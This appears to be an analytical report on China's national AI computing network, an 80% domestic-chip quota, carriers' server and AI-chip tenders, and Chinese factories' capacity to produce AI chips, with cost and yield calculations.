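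The four companies together would spend about 12 times the Chinese plan's annual average of $59 billion in 2026, and Meta alone would spend more than twice that average. In the third quarter the four spent over $210 billion. At that pace, they would spend $59 billion in less than four weeks.

The comparison is between a single state program and the entire capital budgets of four global companies. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and all four companies build data centers outside the United States. Costs are also lower in China. Bloomberg cites cheaper labor, components and construction, as well as local subsidies, but gives no percentage. Cheaper construction has a limited effect on the total because servers are the largest expense. Even if a dollar bought twice as much in China, the ratio would fall only from 12 to 6.

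The 2 trillion yuan leaves out spending that matters at least as much. MIIT's target of 3.8 trillion yuan for carriers and larger internet companies, which averages 760 billion a year, gives a rough idea of the amount. If the carriers keep investing about 260 billion yuan a year, about 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) remains for Alibaba, Tencent and other internet companies. Adding that to the state plan gives about $133 billion a year and reduces the ratio of American to Chinese spending to between five and six. The NDRC's figure of 4 trillion yuan gives a similar result, with $118 billion a year and a ratio of about six.

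Both estimates may be too low for China. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce forecasts $957 billion in capital spending in 2026 by nine companies: the four American firms, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Subtracting the four firms' own guidance leaves roughly $217 billion to $237 billion for Oracle and the four Chinese companies. This is only a loose upper limit on the Chinese part, because Oracle is a large builder and TrendForce may count spending differently from the companies. Still, Chinese internet companies could invest well over $74 billion a year.

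Using the 5 trillion yuan figure instead, which comes to $147 billion a year, would overstate China's position because at least three-fifths of it is for the power grid. In the United States, utilities pay for most grid construction, so that spending is not in the technology companies' budgets.

The American figure is also rising, whereas the Chinese one is a five-year average. The four companies' 2026 spending plans totaled about $640 billion in January and had grown by at least $80 billion by October. TrendForce expects spending by the nine companies it tracks to grow another 60% in 2027. If the four American companies' spending grew at that rate and the Chinese plan stayed at $59 billion a year, the ratio would rise from 12 to about 20.

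## How would one national computing network work?

China plans to spend less on data centers than the big American companies, so it has more reason to keep its chips in use. The national computing network would match users with idle machines in other cities. It would work like a booking system for many separate data centers rather than one giant computer, because training the largest models still usually requires chips in one place. By late August 2026, officials could monitor about two-thirds of China's AI computing power, but scheduling jobs across different owners' machines was still in trials.

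### From a request to a bill

People's Daily reported in September that an animation studio in the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area sends its rendering, the calculation of finished frames, to data centers in Gui'an, hundreds of kilometers inland. To submit such a job through the network, the studio would log in to a platform and enter the number of chips, the memory and the software it needs, along with a deadline.

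To answer requests, the platform needs a current list of free machines, so MIIT's 2025 action plan calls for every computing resource to have a standard code that records its owner, industry, location, type and specification. It also calls for operators to adopt a shared interface so that outside software can check which machines are free and start jobs on them.

Scheduling software rules out sites with unsuitable chips and compares the rest by price, delay and waiting time. At the Zhengzhou supercomputing site, users submit a task online and the system chooses the machines, according to Henan Daily. Elsewhere, people still do some of this work. Xinhua reported in July that when a technology company sent an urgent training request to a data center in Jianyang, Sichuan, employees matched it with computing capacity.

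Next the studio sends its files to Gui'an. A signal gets there in milliseconds, according to People's Daily, but large files take much longer. Sending 500 gigabytes of images takes about 67 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and less than seven minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Moving some jobs therefore costs more than it saves.

The site runs the program, which usually comes bundled with all its supporting software, and returns the results. MIIT wants providers to try billing by the "card-hour", one AI chip used for one hour. New users at Zhengzhou get a free package worth about 1,000 yuan, with 200 card-hours, 10 million tokens of model use and 500 gigabytes of storage, according to ScienceNet, a Chinese science news site. That implies a price of at most 5 yuan per card-hour. The package is enough to test a program, but training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take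 about 4 million card-hours even on Nvidia's H200. The amount of computing in a card-hour also depends on the chip, so MIIT's plan calls for common rules on measurement and pricing.

### Hubs, clusters and cables

Officials describe the physical layout as "8+10+3", meaning eight hubs, ten clusters and three areas where planners coordinate computing with electricity. Four of the hubs are close to large groups of customers: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, offer cheaper land and power. The clusters are the specific places within the hubs where planners want data centers, such as Gui'an in Guizhou.

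Some of the new sites are large. Xinhua reported that a center under construction in the Qingyang cluster in Gansu will have room for more than 8,800 high-density racks and up to 108 EFLOPS of computing power. If that figure is for 16-bit precision, the center would equal about 5% of China's capacity in June 2026.

By the end of 2025, China had 145 trunk cables around the hubs, according to China.com.cn's report on the NDRC's June briefing. The commission says signals take less than 20 milliseconds to travel between hubs, or from any province to a hub. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in glass fiber, so it can cover about 4,000 kilometers in 20 milliseconds. The commission's figure is almost certainly for one direction, because Urumqi, in the far west, is roughly 3,000 kilometers from the Yangtze River Delta, and a round trip would take at least 30 milliseconds.

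A chatbot user would hardly notice a round trip of 40 milliseconds, since the answer takes seconds to produce. A factory robot or an online game may need a faster response, so MIIT also plans regional centers and small "edge" sites near users.

Carriers are still adding capacity. China Telecom is laying a cable from Xi'an to Chongqing along a high-speed railway, and the project's manager told People's Daily that the new generation of cable carries 16 times as much data as the last. China Daily reported that by June 2026 China had more than 70 transmission routes connecting hubs and other key areas, and that the authorities had approved 17 regional interconnection nodes.

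### Which jobs can move?

Inference is easy to move between sites if each has a copy of the model, since a question takes up only a few kilobytes. Batch jobs such as rendering, which have a deadline but no user waiting, are also easy to move if their files aren't too large.

Training is much harder to spread out because the chips constantly exchange results. In Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a supernode of 384 AI chips, each chip can send about 2.8 terabits per second to the others, for a total of nearly 1,100 terabits per second. A modern long-distance pair of fibers carries 32 terabits per second, over 80 channels of 400 gigabits each, so matching the links inside one supernode would take about 34 pairs. Delays differ even more, from a few microseconds inside the machine to as many as 20,000 between distant cities.

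Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 1 EFLOPS of chips, with half of them in each of two cities. If the chips process 4 million tokens before each update, at 40% of their rated speed, the calculation takes

(6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^6) / (0.4 × 10^18) = 6 seconds.

The two cities must then exchange their corrections to the model. At 16 bits per parameter, each city sends 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds on a 100-gigabit line. The chips would work for 6 seconds out of every 22. A 400-gigabit line cuts the exchange to 4 seconds, and engineers can overlap part of the exchange with the next calculation.

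So training across distant data centers is still possible. Google trained the first Gemini Ultra model in 2023 across several data centers connected by its own very fast links. The same year, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before sharing an update. With an exchange every 500 steps, the two cities in the example would lose 16 seconds about every 50 minutes. In tests on small models, the method worked about as well as constant exchange.

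Some exchanges between chips still have to stay local. Developers often split each layer of a large model among several chips, which swap partial results several times per layer. With 100 layers and four swaps in each, a delay of 20 milliseconds per swap would add 8 seconds to every pass through the model. Inside a supernode, the same 400 swaps add about a thousandth of a second in total.

Ten pooled data centers with 500 chips each can serve many chatbot users, but they are a poor substitute for 5,000 chips in one building. Even jobs that fit in one site need its machines for a long time. An AI research institute in Henan, which is building a database of targets for cancer treatment, told Henan Daily that one training run takes about 500 chips and 400,000 card-hours, or more than a month of continuous work. When the institute rented scattered commercial capacity, its runs often stopped halfway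 because owners took machines back or other customers moved ahead in the queue.

### Different chips, different software

A scheduler also has to deal with chips from Nvidia, Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon, which don't run the same programs. Developers have written most AI programs for Nvidia's software, CUDA. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, and Cambricon and Hygon supply their own tools. A customer whose program runs only on CUDA can't use an idle Huawei chip until somebody adapts the program. Even then, the program may run slowly if it uses operations that the new chip handles badly.

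Mixing chip brands within one training job is harder still. If two chips get equal shares of the work and one is twice as fast, the faster chip waits half the time. The scheduler could give it two-thirds of the work, but the right split depends on the model, because one chip may be better at arithmetic and another at moving data. The brands also use different software to exchange results, and small rounding differences can make errors hard to trace.

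Tom's Hardware's *China's top chipmaker warns that rushed AI data center capacity could remain* calls a national network "exceedingly hard" to develop for this reason. The difficulty is greatest for training. For inference, an operator can prepare a separate version of the model for each brand of chip and send each request to a site that has the right one.

The common codes and interfaces in MIIT's standards help software find a machine, start a job and measure its use, but they don't make a CUDA program run on an Ascend chip. To address that, the action plan calls for developers to build libraries of basic AI operations for the new chips. It also sets a research goal of training models with up to 10 trillion parameters on mixed clusters of 100,000 chips.

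Sugon, the supplier of the Zhengzhou site's equipment, already advertises a partial solution. Its system is fully compatible with CUDA and can combine domestic chips from several brands, according to a July report on the news portal iFeng. Such compatibility usually means developers can convert CUDA programs with limited changes, but it doesn't guarantee that the programs will run equally fast.

### How much capacity is idle?

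Many data centers built for the East Data, West Computing project stood idle or ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Reuters. Developers had expected state firms and government bodies to become their main customers, but demand from them fell short. Distance also put off customers who needed fast responses. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that local governments contributed to the problem by racing to meet digital growth targets, often without checking power supplies or actual demand.

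The 20% to 30% range is the best available measurement of the problem, but it describes a group of troubled sites, not the whole country, and predates much of the growth in AI use. Cao Zhiguang, a vice president of Sugon's Henan subsidiary, told Xinhua that scheduling had raised use of the supercomputing internet, a network of linked computing centers, from less than 50% to full load. Sugon sells this equipment, and the claim may describe a busy period, since few computing networks stay full for long.

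Schaefer also cites figures from a Chinese state-backed research institute that put the "cloud utilization rate" at about 28% for China and 60% for the United States. In context, the term seems to mean how much organizations use public cloud services, not the share of AI chips in use.

Even a reliable utilization rate would need a definition. A data center operator may count a chip as used when a customer has rented it, while an engineer would measure how much of the chip's rated speed the customer's program reaches. A site could rent out 90% of its chips and still deliver less than half of its official computing capacity.

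Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has warned that data center capacity could sit idle. On February 11, 2026, he said that companies wanted to build ten years of capacity in one or two years, Gao reported in *China's top chipmaker warns rushed AI capacity could sit idle*. Zhao said that what the centers would do "hasn't been fully thought through". He was talking about the worldwide boom, not only China. His warning deserves some weight because SMIC profits when customers order more chips.

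Nine months later, Zhao said that many customers still could not get enough computing and that supply for AI chips would stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Zhang Tiantian's *中芯国际赵海军：AI算力供不应求，2027年半导体代工产能将非常紧缺* (2026) adds that he thought computing chips might remain scarce even after mid-2028, when memory supply should catch up. Usage figures support his change of tone. Xinhua reported that daily use of AI models in China passed 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, more than 1,000 times the level two years earlier.

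Computing power can be scarce even while some machines sit idle, because a developer who needs 10,000 recent chips gains nothing from an old, half-empty site in another province. The network can help where usable machines are idle and customers don't know about them or can't easily rent them. It can do little for sites with outdated chips, slow internal links or too little power.

### From monitoring to scheduling

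Several official platforms now cover parts of the network.

| Platform | Who is behind it | Reach reported between July and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National monitoring and scheduling platform | NDRC and National Data Administration | 1,450 EFLOPS monitored; more than 20 scheduling organizations on a test version |
| China Computing Platform | MIIT | All 31 provincial-level regions; over 200 providers and 2,000 products on its marketplace |
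| National supercomputing internet | Government ministries | 250,000 AI cards and more than 1.4 million registered users |

The first row comes from Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). Its 1,450 EFLOPS equals about 66% of China's capacity in June. Xinhua had put the share at about 70% in July. If that share applied to the March total, about 1,320 EFLOPS would have been connected then, so the share probably fell because China added machines faster than it connected them.

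People's Posts and Telecommunications News, a newspaper under MIIT, reported in September that the ministry's platform had expanded from ten regions in August 2025 to the whole country. The newspaper called the result integrated monitoring and listed faster progress on integrated scheduling as a next step. Scheduling would require each site's owner to let outside customers' jobs run there, not just provide data for monitoring.

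Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute, gave a timetable in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). The first stage, a live national database of computing capacity, was about 70% complete. Over the next five years, the network would begin to coordinate jobs within companies or between partner firms, but not yet for the public. A service that moves jobs freely among providers, without users knowing where their jobs run, could take one or two decades.

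On this timetable, China could meet the 2028 target for standardized connections and still be far from a single national service. The remaining obstacles are partly commercial. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that it was still undecided how scheduling should work, whether one body should be in charge and how participants would divide the income. A carrier with spare computing capacity may prefer to sell it to its own customers rather than share the fee with a national platform.

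### The Zhengzhou node

The largest working example is in Zhengzhou, a rail and telecom center in Henan province outside the eight hubs. The core node of the national supercomputing internet opened there in July 2026. Global Times' *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online* (2026) says the node can offer users more than 100,000 AI cards. At the end of July, the NDRC said tens of thousands of domestic chips were running there, according to China Science Daily, so some of the 100,000 cards may not yet have been in use.

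The Zhengzhou cluster appears to be the largest cluster of domestic chips connected to the supercomputing internet. Henan Daily wrongly calls it the world's only single cluster of 100,000 cards. Elon Musk's xAI assembled 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 2024.

Sun Wei, an engineer at the site, told Henan Daily that the hardest part was the internal network, because ordinary Ethernet was not fast enough for so many cards. Sugon spent three years developing its own network, ScaleFabric. The servers sit in a fluid that boils at 50 degrees Celsius and carries away their heat.

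The best evidence that the cluster works as one machine is an atomic simulation that a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute ran on 45,000 cards. The simulation doesn't show how well the cluster trains language models, which use lower-precision arithmetic and different communication patterns. The cluster also illustrates the limits of the wider network, because its engineers got so many chips to work together by putting them in one place and connecting them with special links.

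### Matching computing with power

China's data centers used 170 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, People's Daily reported, an average of about 19 gigawatts. Consumption in the eight hubs had grown by about 39.5% a year over three years, to about 2.7 times its starting level. Officials want to meet more of this demand with wind and solar power, and to plan new data centers and power lines together.

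The simplest method is to build data centers beside the power plants. In Zhongwei, on the edge of the Tengger Desert, four dedicated lines connect a 500-megawatt solar plant to a nearby computing park. A China Mobile manager told Xinhua that the park saves 100 million yuan a year on electricity compared with a site on the east coast. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so the park also needs wind power, batteries or the public grid. The NDRC has described combining direct lines from solar plants with long-term contracts for wind power.

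A data center can also adjust its demand. At a park in Zhangjiakou, northwest of Beijing, operators run more jobs when wind and solar output is high, and use stored energy to manage fluctuations in load. Batch work suits this because it can wait a few hours. A network could also send some chatbot requests, which can't wait, to a region with spare power.

Electricity savings alone rarely justify pausing a busy chip. If a chip and its share of the cooling draw 1 kilowatt, and power costs 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, an hour's pause saves 0.4 yuan. At Zhengzhou's implied price, the operator could lose up to 5 yuan in sales. Operators with plenty of customers will therefore prefer using batteries to pausing chips, and flexible demand will come mostly from underused machines.

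In September the State Council called for faster work on direct renewable supply and on projects that combine generation, storage and data centers, according to Economic Information Daily. But the NDRC's spokesperson, Li Chao, had acknowledged in June that planning and pricing still obstructed coordination between computing and the grid. Data center operators will shift work to suit the power supply only if electricity prices make it worthwhile.

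## What would an 80% domestic share require of buyers?

China's state carriers already seem to buy mostly Chinese hardware, so an 80% domestic share might change little in their new orders. For other buyers, the requirement could be strict or easy to meet, depending on how officials measure the share. Bloomberg's sources spoke of "at least 80% of technology such as AI chips" but did not say whether this means 80% of the number of chips, the computing power or the money spent.

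### Eighty Chinese chips and twenty foreign ones

Take a data center with 80 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 20 from Nvidia. Huawei rates its CloudMatrix 384 supernode at 300 P at 16-bit precision, or about 0.78 P per chip. Nvidia rates the H200 at 0.99 P and the B200, from its newer Blackwell generation, at about 2.25 P. If the foreign chips are H200s, the domestic share of computing power is

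(80 × 0.78) / (80 × 0.78 + 20 × 0.99) ≈ 76%.

With B200s it falls to 58%, although the center has the same number of Chinese chips.

| Method of counting | Domestic share |
|---|---|
| Units | 80% |
| Computing power, with H200s | 76% |
| Computing power, with B200s | 58% |
| Money, if a foreign chip costs half as much as a Chinese one | 89% |
| Money, if both cost the same | 80% |
| Money, if a foreign chip costs twice as much | 67% |

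A buyer of 100 chips would need about 84 Ascends to reach 80% of computing power if the rest were H200s, or about 92 if the rest were B200s. With a weaker Chinese chip of 0.5 P, 80 domestic chips and 20 B200s would give a domestic share of only 47%.

The money rows use price ratios because Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for these chips. Some evidence on Chinese prices comes from the brokerage Guolian Minsheng, cited in 东方财富网's *超节点招标密集落地 两大运营商超550亿元算力集采来袭* (2026), which calculated an average of about 570,000 yuan per AI chip, including switches and storage, from a China Mobile purchase. When the domestic share is measured by money, it rises if Chinese suppliers raise their prices, even without any additional computing power.

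Officials would also have to decide whether the 80% share applies to new purchases or to all installed capacity. Suppose an operator has 100 P of capacity, half of it foreign. If the rule covers only new purchases, 80% of the next order must be Chinese. If it covers all installed capacity, the operator must add 150 P of Chinese capacity to reach 80%, or scrap working Nvidia chips.

Shanghai has used two of these methods. SMM (2024) reported that the city's 2024 plan called for domestic chips to exceed 50% of the computing chips in new AI data centers by 2025. The plan set a separate 50% target for storage, so Chinese disks could not offset foreign AI chips. A year later, the city's economy and information commission switched to measuring the share by computing power. Its *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）* (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025) aims for 200 EFLOPS by 2027, more than 70% of it "self-controllable".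 The data center in the example would meet the 70% target if its foreign chips were H200s, but not if they were B200s.

### Racks, cables and cooling

"Technology" could also include the equipment around the chips. China has large manufacturers of racks, cables, cooling systems and power equipment, so a buyer can easily get all of these from Chinese suppliers. If AI chips account for a fraction c of the spending and everything else is Chinese, the part of the chip budget that must go to domestic chips is

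1 − 0.2/c.

If chips take half of the money and everything else is Chinese, only 60% of the chip budget has to go to Chinese chips. If chips take 40%, that falls to half of the chip budget. At 20%, the buyer could use only foreign chips and still report an 80% domestic share. That last case is unrealistic because AI chips are normally the largest expense. Still, counting the other equipment could turn an 80% rule into something like a 60% rule for chips.

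The word "supplier" is just as vague. Lenovo, a Chinese company, sells servers with Nvidia chips, and those servers could count as entirely Chinese if officials looked only at the seller. Some of Huawei's own equipment might count as partly foreign if they looked at where each part was made. A rule meant to keep out Nvidia and AMD would have to name AI chips as a separate category, as Shanghai did in 2024.

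### The official 80% threshold

China's government procurement rules already contain an 80% threshold for domestic products, but it works differently from the reported quota. Under a State Council notice in force since January 2026, if a supplier offers several products and those meeting the Chinese standard make up at least 80% of their total cost, officials deduct 20% from the price of the whole offer when they compare bids. A qualifying bid of 100 million yuan is treated as 80 million and beats a foreign bid of 85 million on price, though the government still pays the full 100 million.

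The notice defines a Chinese product by where it is made, not by who owns the manufacturer. The Ministry of Finance has five years to set a minimum share of Chinese-made components for each product. Until it does, final production in China is enough, as long as it turns the parts into a genuinely new product. A server assembled in China around an imported Nvidia chip would therefore probably qualify for now. Goods made in China's bonded zones, which have special customs rules, also count, according to guidance from the finance and industry ministries. The notice also forbids buyers from specifying a brand or restricting where the brand's owner comes from.

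Under Shanghai's instructions for applying the rule, services count toward the domestic share as well as goods. A 100 million yuan contract with 30 million in qualifying services, 50 million in Chinese-made hardware and 20 million in imported hardware would therefore reach 80%, although only 71% of the hardware is Chinese-made.

Nothing connects this threshold to the figure in Bloomberg's report. The threshold gives suppliers a price advantage but does not oblige anyone to buy Chinese products. In addition, China's procurement law covers government bodies and public institutions, not companies such as China Mobile. But the drafters of the data center plan could borrow the threshold's method, which officials already know how to apply. Nvidia would then have considerably more room to sell chips than Bloomberg's sources suggested.

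### Would 80% tighten the existing rules?

An 80% domestic share would require buyers to use more Chinese chips than the rule reported in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China mandates domestic firms source 50% of chips from Chinese producers*, which retold a South China Morning Post story, described a requirement for publicly owned data centers to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. The evidence for a national rule is thin. PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators to source more than* attributes the claim to an adviser in the data center industry, who said that Shanghai's 50% target had become mandatory nationwide.

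Guidance reported in November 2025 was much stricter. Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) relied on two unnamed people, who said that new projects with any state money could use only domestic AI chips. Developers of projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide individually on projects that were further along. One private company in the northwest had to suspend its project because it had received state money and planned to use Nvidia chips.

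Reuters found that most Chinese data centers have had some state funding, so the guidance could affect much of the industry. But Reuters' sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in some provinces. Tom's Hardware later left out that uncertainty and described a complete bar on foreign AI chips in state-funded projects.

If the bar does apply nationwide, an 80% quota for AI chips at each new state-funded site would loosen it, because operators could again buy one foreign chip in five. That is hard to square with the claim by Bloomberg's sources that the plan would effectively squeeze out Nvidia and AMD. Two other readings fit better:

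- The 80% may be an average for the whole network, including older and private sites. If 60% of the network's chips were in sites that use only domestic chips, and the other 40% were in sites split evenly between Chinese and foreign chips, the average would be exactly 80%.
- It may cover all technology, with the bar on foreign AI chips still in force. The foreign 20% would then consist of other things, such as memory, network parts and software.

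The 80% share seems slightly more likely to be an average across the network, because the plan would connect existing data centers, many of which have Nvidia chips. Under either reading, state-funded sites would gain no new permission to buy foreign AI chips. The quota would mainly affect operators of older or privately funded sites, if it applied to them at all.

Local governments also encourage buyers to choose domestic chips by subsidizing their electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had increased subsidies that could halve the electricity bills of large data centers using domestic chips. The savings are small compared with the price of the hardware. If a chip and its share of the cooling draw 2 kilowatts around the clock at 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, halving the bill saves about 3,500 yuan a year. Over five years, that is about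 3% of the 570,000 yuan that China Mobile paid per chip. The subsidy can offset the cost of the extra electricity that less efficient chips use, but it is unlikely to persuade an operator that strongly prefers Nvidia.

### The list of approved chips

The government also publishes lists of products that have passed a "secure and reliable" review. Two state evaluation centers run it, one for information security and one for the protection of state secrets. In May 2026 they approved AI chips for the first time, according to MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026). The nine chips came from seven companies:

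| Company | Chips approved in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Huawei | Ascend 310, Ascend 910 |
| Alibaba | Zhenwu M530, Zhenwu M890 |
| Biren | Biren 166 |
| Hygon | DCU-3G |
| Iluvatar CoreX | KCC-V100X |
| MetaX | MXC600 |
| Moore Threads | PH100 |

DIGITIMES (2026) reported that all nine received Level I, the lowest of three levels. Yicai Global's *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* reported that the list omitted Cambricon, often called China's Nvidia, and Kunlunxin, which grew out of the internet company Baidu.

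The centers announced further results on September 20. According to the technology site IT168, they gave Huawei's newer Ascend 950 a Level II rating and approved Kunlunxin's M100 at Level I, bringing the number of approved AI chips to eleven. IT168 wrongly calls this the first time AI chips had their own category, since they had one in May.

The reviewers look at where the main design and production steps take place, who owns the intellectual property, and whether the company can keep supplying and supporting the product. Approval lasts three years. IT168 warns against treating the level as a measure of competitiveness, and a buyer can't use it to judge how fast a chip trains a model.

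The list matters most to government offices and to industries such as finance, energy, telecoms and transport, which consult it when they choose equipment, according to 中华网's *银河麒麟高级服务器操作系统V11 SP1通过安全可靠测评II级评定* (2026). That article promotes an operating system on the list, so it may overstate the list's importance. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* also describes the review as certification for state procurement. Listing makes a chip easier for a cautious state buyer to choose, but it doesn't guarantee orders, and being left off the list doesn't amount to a ban.

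### What the carriers buy

A carrier invites bids by publishing the quantity, the technical requirements and often a maximum price. It usually splits the order among several of the server makers that bid. These tenders are the best public evidence of what state firms buy.

| Buyer and date (2026) | Purchase | Value | Status on December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, April | Nearly 63,000 general-purpose servers | 17.7 billion yuan | Winners named by July |
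| China Telecom, June | 40,000 general-purpose servers | Up to 11.55 billion yuan | Winners named |
| China Mobile, September | Supernodes with 20,480 AI chips | 11.6 to 11.7 billion yuan | Five winners named |
| China Telecom, November | 5,248 AI servers | Up to 25.8 billion yuan | Bids due December 7 |
| China Mobile, November | Supernodes with 52,160 AI chips | About 30 billion yuan (brokerage estimate) | No award yet |

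China Telecom's 40,000 servers run on general-purpose processors, not AI chips, and handle jobs such as websites, databases and billing. Liu (2026) explains in *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance* that 28,000 of them use Arm processors, a design common in phones, and belong to the ecosystem around Huawei's Kunpeng chips. The other 12,000 are "C86" machines, a label for Chinese platforms that can run software written for Intel and AMD processors. China Telecom didn't need a percentage quota because it defined both parts of the order in terms that favor Chinese processors.

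Huawei did not bid. The six winners of the Arm package all have public links to Huawei's Kunpeng processors, though the notices don't name the processors. *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 智东西, reports leading bids of 8.15 billion yuan for the Arm package and 3.29 billion for the C86 package. These total 99% of the price ceiling, so competition did little to lower the price.

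The other two carriers buy similar equipment. More than 40,000 of the servers in China Mobile's April tender use Arm processors, according to Liu. The telecom news site C114通信网 put the completed purchase at 17.7 billion yuan in *177亿元！中国移动2026-2027年PC服务器集采落地，谁是最大赢家？* (2026). In 2025, China Unicom sought 87,000 servers, most of them from the Huawei and Hygon ecosystems.

These purchases are evidence that the carriers can do without Intel and AMD for a large part of their ordinary computing. They are weaker evidence about AI, where Nvidia's software makes switching harder. They also show that measuring the domestic share by number of servers could be misleading. China Telecom's ordinary servers cost up to about 289,000 yuan each, while its AI tender allows up to 4.9 million yuan per server, including a share of the switches and storage. At those prices, a site with 80 ordinary Chinese servers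 and 20 foreign AI servers would be 80% Chinese by number of servers but 19% by spending.

China Mobile's September tender covered 20,480 AI chips. By late October, the company had chosen five suppliers: Huakun Zhenyu (6,144), PowerLeader (5,120), Huaqi Zhihui (4,096), Baixin (3,072) and Shenzhou Kuntai (2,048). 智东西 describes all five as partners in China's domestic computing industry. The coverage identifies only Huaqi's chips, which are Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips, according to 中金在线's *258亿电信超节点集采落地* (2026), an investment commentary. The order was probably entirely Chinese, which would put it well above an 80% quota, but the published shares are for server makers, not chip designers.

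The award also helps to check the price of 570,000 yuan per chip. Huaqi's parent company, Dahua, announced a contract of about 2.63 billion yuan, which works out at 642,000 yuan per chip. The difference is close to China's 13% value-added tax, so the brokerage's average probably leaves out tax. (China Mobile owns more than 5% of Dahua, which makes the contract a related-party deal.)

China Telecom's November tender is larger in value. If each of the 5,248 servers holds eight AI chips, a common arrangement, the order covers about 42,000 chips at up to 614,000 yuan each with tax, close to what China Mobile paid. One server type must work in clusters of up to 1,024 chips, and the other in clusters of up to 256. After the award, suppliers must pay for and pass a performance test on a complete cluster, and China Telecom will reject equipment that fails. This gives the carrier some protection against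 chips that perform worse in use than their specifications suggest.

Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026) presents the tender as a real-world test of domestic chips. But the newspaper describes demanding performance requirements and mentions no rule that the chips must be Chinese. Up to five suppliers can win contracts, and it may again be hard to tell from their names who made the chips.

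Other state-linked buyers are more explicit. Shanghai Pudong Development Bank awarded a contract of about 280 million yuan in November for supernodes with Ascend chips, Eastmoney reported. China Broadnet, a smaller state telecom company, instead asked for at least 435 petaflops of computing power at 16-bit precision, on a budget of about 720 million yuan.

The carriers' orders are also growing quickly. Caixin reported that China Mobile and China Telecom are using multiyear purchases to secure equipment for later construction. The three AI tenders in the table total about 115,000 chips and 67 billion yuan, or about a sixth of the reported plan's average annual spending. China Mobile's chairman, Chen Zhongyue, expects the company's computing-related investment to exceed 100 billion yuan in 2027, up from about 35 billion implied by its 2026 budget.

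## How many AI chips can Chinese factories make?

Chinese companies will probably deliver 2 million to 3 million AI chips in 2026, including 1.1 million to 1.5 million from Huawei. High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Chinese memory makers can supply enough for only about 240,000 Huawei chips this year, so Huawei also relies on slower memory and a dwindling stock of foreign memory. The processors are also difficult to make, but estimates of China's factory capacity vary so widely that it is hard to tell how much this limits production.

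### From wafers to processors

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. Over several months a factory builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, then cuts it into rectangles called dies. The Ascend 950, Huawei's current chip, has two compute dies that work together as one processor. The number of processors a factory can make each month is

wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per processor.

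Yield is the share of dies that work. Factories test dies before assembly, so a bad one doesn't spoil its partner.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimates that each compute die in the Ascend 950 measures about 400 square millimeters. About 143 of these fit on a wafer, after allowing for waste around the edge.

SMIC, which makes most of these dies, doesn't publish yields for its advanced lines. Engineers often estimate yield by assuming that defects occur at random, so that a die of area A works with probability e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for Huawei's phone processors, which measure 137 square millimeters each. At the same defect density, about 35% of 400-square-millimeter dies and 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work.

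The 70% is an assumption, but a reported yield provides a rough check. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports a yield of about 20% for Cambricon's largest dies. The formula gives 18% for a die of 665 square millimeters, the size Huawei used in its earlier 910C. Designers can switch off a faulty section of a die and sell the rest, so usable yields may be higher than the formula gives.

The estimates of capacity disagree much more. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Five months later the newspaper Nikkei's sources gave a current figure of fewer than 20,000 for the whole country, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).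 With 20,000 wafers a month and a yield of 35%, the formula gives

20,000 × 143 × 0.35 ÷ 2 ≈ 500,000 Ascend 950s a month,

or 6 million a year, if SMIC made nothing else on these lines.

| Wafers per month used for the Ascend 950 | Chips per year at 20% yield | At 35% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 million | 1.5 million | 2.1 million |
| 20,000 | 3.4 million | 6.0 million | 8.6 million |
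| 60,000 | 10.3 million | 18.0 million | 25.7 million |

SMIC does make other things on them, above all Huawei's phone processors. Suppose Huawei needs 40 million of these a year, and Cambricon meets its target of 500,000 AI chips with one large die in each. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's AI chips in 2026 then lead to the following demand for wafers, before any losses in packaging:

| Product | Units in 2026 | Working dies per wafer | Wafers per month |
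|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processors | 40 million (assumed) | 314 | 10,600 |
| Ascend 950 | 1.07 million | 50 | 3,600 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 14 | 5,100 |
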